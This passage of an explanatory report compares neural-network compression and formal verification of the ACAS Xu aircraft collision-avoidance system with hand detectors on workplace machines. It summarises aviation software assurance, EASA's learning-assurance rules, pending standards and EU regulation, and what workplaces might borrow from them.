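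The study covered 304,000 boxes, all for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation and were flying at one fixed pair of speeds. The two best networks agreed with the table about 95% to 96% of the time. The stored entries took up at most 162 kB, but the networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, both more than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had thought suitable for older hardware.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested smaller networks on two simplified, open-source systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes reproduced at least 97% of the table. Including the stored corrections, the turning system was almost 1,000 times smaller than its table, and the vertical system was more than ten times smaller.

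The check compared the network with the table at every grid point, so it needed no solver. Its guarantee covers only those points. The software could extend the guarantee to every input the network receives by rounding each one to the nearest grid point, as the original system does. But rounding would also remove the smooth output that seems to have made the network better than the table.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on the complete systems, whose tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones. A hybrid that always matches its table will also reproduce any mistake in it.

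A network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a branching series of yes-or-no questions, which can reproduce a table exactly. If it fits on the aircraft's computer, this option would be preferable under the nuclear regulators' advice to use the simplest technology that can do the task.

### Why a camera is different

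Verification tools have improved since 2017. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of an annual competition, which had 16 regular and nine extended sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original solver to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. But according to a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance that Christensen and colleagues cite, no existing tool can both settle every question and handle large networks. Faster tools estimate the outer limits of a network's output, but these estimates are sometimes too loose to settle the question.

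The main problem with a hand detector is that there is no reference to check it against, and better tools would not solve that. For ACAS Xu, the table gives the right advisory for every point on the grid, and engineers can write rules such as "never advise 'clear' when an intruder is directly ahead". Images of hands have no such table or rules.

Christensen and colleagues compared every input in their grid with a reference. Doing the same for black-and-white pictures of only 10 by 10 pixels would be impossible even if a reference existed, because there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures.

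A solver can prove that small changes to a picture, such as making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, don't change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues ran the equivalent check on five ACAS Xu situations. In three, no change up to the largest size they tested altered the advisory, but in the other two a smaller change did. The same check on 300 photographs of hands would cover only small variations of those photographs, and a picture of the next worker's glove would almost certainly not be among them.

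ACAS Xu also relies on measurements from other equipment. If its sensors misplace the intruder, even a fully verified network will give an advisory that suits the reported position rather than the actual one. A hand detector has to locate the hand itself, whereas ACAS Xu leaves locating the intruder to its sensors.

The method could suit the part of a workplace system that comes after detection. Suppose radio tags measure the positions and speeds of a forklift and a worker, and a small network controls the brake. The network would have few inputs, and engineers could specify exactly when it must brake. But if the rule is that clear, they could probably program it directly. They would still need separate evidence about the tags' measurement errors.

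### How aviation approves ordinary software

Aviation engineers start with what would happen if a function failed. The worse the result, the higher the design assurance level, which determines how thoroughly developers have to work:

| Failure condition | Typical result | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | B |
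| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a little more work | D |

Software whose failure has no effect on safety is at level E. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate such a low rate by flying, so software approval relies mainly on evidence about how the developers worked.

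The main software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement may make the software do something nobody asked for.

At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If the software gives an alert when an intruder is close and approaching, one pair of tests changes only whether it is close, another changes only whether it is approaching, and the result must change in both pairs. People other than the developers must do much of the checking, and the required independence increases with the level.

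These checks reveal little about a neural network. The program that runs it is a few loops that multiply and add, so a single input can execute nearly every line. The tests may therefore cover all the code but leave almost all of the learned behaviour unexamined.

Continuing airworthiness is the work of keeping every aircraft safe throughout its life, after approval. Manufacturers investigate reported failures, and maintenance organisations record what they inspect and replace. If a fault makes a type of aircraft unsafe, the authority can order all operators of that type to repair their aircraft or stop flying them. Manufacturers also need approval for significant design changes.

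### What the European regulator adds for trained models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. For models that learn from data, it extends the usual process with what it calls learning assurance. Under EASA's March 2024 concept paper, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has never received. The paper covers only frozen models, which do not learn during operation.

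Developers first define the operating conditions for the whole system and for the model. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, the system conditions might include the types of runway, the time of day and the heaviest rain. The model conditions add details such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one condition can depend on another. For example, the limit on blur might be stricter at dusk than at noon. Specialists review whether the list of conditions is complete, and the system has to detect inputs outside those conditions.

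The data must then match these conditions. EASA asks developers to document the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, and every later change. Developers must keep the training and test data separate, with stricter separation for more critical uses, and may fill gaps with simulated data. Once the system is in service, it records data for safety monitoring and accident investigations, and developers check whether conditions have drifted from those in the training data.

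Much of this resembles AMLAS, the method for building a safety case, but EASA can refuse to approve an aircraft if the evidence is inadequate. The instructions are still quite general. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define the operating conditions, on which the rest of the process depends.

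The requirements also depend on how much people are involved. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Software sorts flight data for later study |
| 1 | The system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts | A remote pilot receives a suggested turn and makes it |
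| 2 | The system can decide and act while a person oversees it | The aircraft turns by itself, and the remote pilot can override it |
| 3 | The system acts with little or no human involvement | The aircraft turns with no pilot supervising |

The same network could therefore be at level 1, 2 or 3, depending on how an operator uses it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. For example, a pilot who needs ten seconds to understand an encounter cannot make an informed decision to override the turn if a collision is eight seconds away.

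The 2024 concept paper also initially restricts models trained on labelled examples to functions below assurance levels A and B, and models that learn from unlabelled data to functions at level D. EASA cites limited experience and missing methods as the reasons, and will revisit the restrictions as experience grows.

Collision avoidance would probably exceed this limit, since a wrong advisory could cause a crash. Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets could ease certification because they guarantee the right output. But the concept paper doesn't allow a lower assurance level for any item inside a component that contains a trained model, so even a proven fallback might not be enough. Less critical uses are more promising. Researchers have shown that some, such as recognising runway signs, can follow ordinary assurance methods up to level C.

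### Rules still in preparation in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA presents them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

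In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

The aviation industry's standard for equipment with machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce it, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)), when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). In early December 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting information and worked examples by mid-2027, so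 the first users may have to apply the standard without them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use. In August 2025, the FAA held a technical meeting on machine learning, where the standards committee presented its draft.

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the EU's basic aviation law in July 2026. It also moved machinery's high-risk AI duties into machinery law, but the aviation change is smaller and adds a paragraph to each of seven articles. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text. When the Commission makes rules under these articles for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The existing aviation authorities remain in charge and their approval procedures still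 apply, so a manufacturer won't face a separate AI Act examination. However, it can't tell exactly what it will have to prove until EASA and the Commission finish the detailed rules.

### What workplaces could take from aviation

Traceability would transfer easily to workplace machines. If a saw's hand detector misses a bandaged finger, the manufacturer should be able to find out which model version was running, which pictures it was trained on and whether any showed a bandage. This requires careful records from the start of development, but no aviation expertise.

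Specifying operating conditions for the camera as well as the workplace would also help. A building firm can check a supplier's limits on brightness, lens dirt and mounting height, particularly if the system measures these and warns when a limit is exceeded, but it can't judge what counts as an unusual picture for a model.

The most valuable practice may be incident reporting without blame. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report dangerous events, normally within 72 hours. Employers may not punish people for what they report, except in cases such as deliberate misconduct. Authorities share the reports to help others avoid the same dangers. EASA's *NPA 2025-102* (2025) proposes guidance to bring the rules on maintenance and design into line with this law.

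Sharing reports makes rare errors easier to detect. Suppose a crane's detector tends to miss people who kneel, causing one near miss per site every ten years. No single site would notice a pattern, but if 500 sites reported to the same place, it would receive about one such report a week. Crane operators would have to trust that they wouldn't lose their jobs for reporting, and the reports would have to reach the manufacturer.

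Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, so an authority can know their designs and staff well, whereas panel saws, forklifts and site cameras come from many companies, most of them small. The cost of assurance is also easier to absorb for an aircraft than for a saw.

Pilots hold licences and regularly practise handling failures in simulators, but a building worker may spend only one working week at a site whose cameras are new to them. A safety argument that depends on the user recognising a faulty alert is therefore much weaker on a building site than in a cockpit, unless the employer provides comparable training.

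Aviation authorities can also ground an entire fleet until operators correct a fault. Workplace regulators can stop a dangerous machine or have a product withdrawn, but they may not know where all the other units are. A supplier whose cameras are connected to the internet could send a correction to every site within hours. But if no authority receives fault reports, the supplier alone would decide whether the fault was serious enough to disclose.
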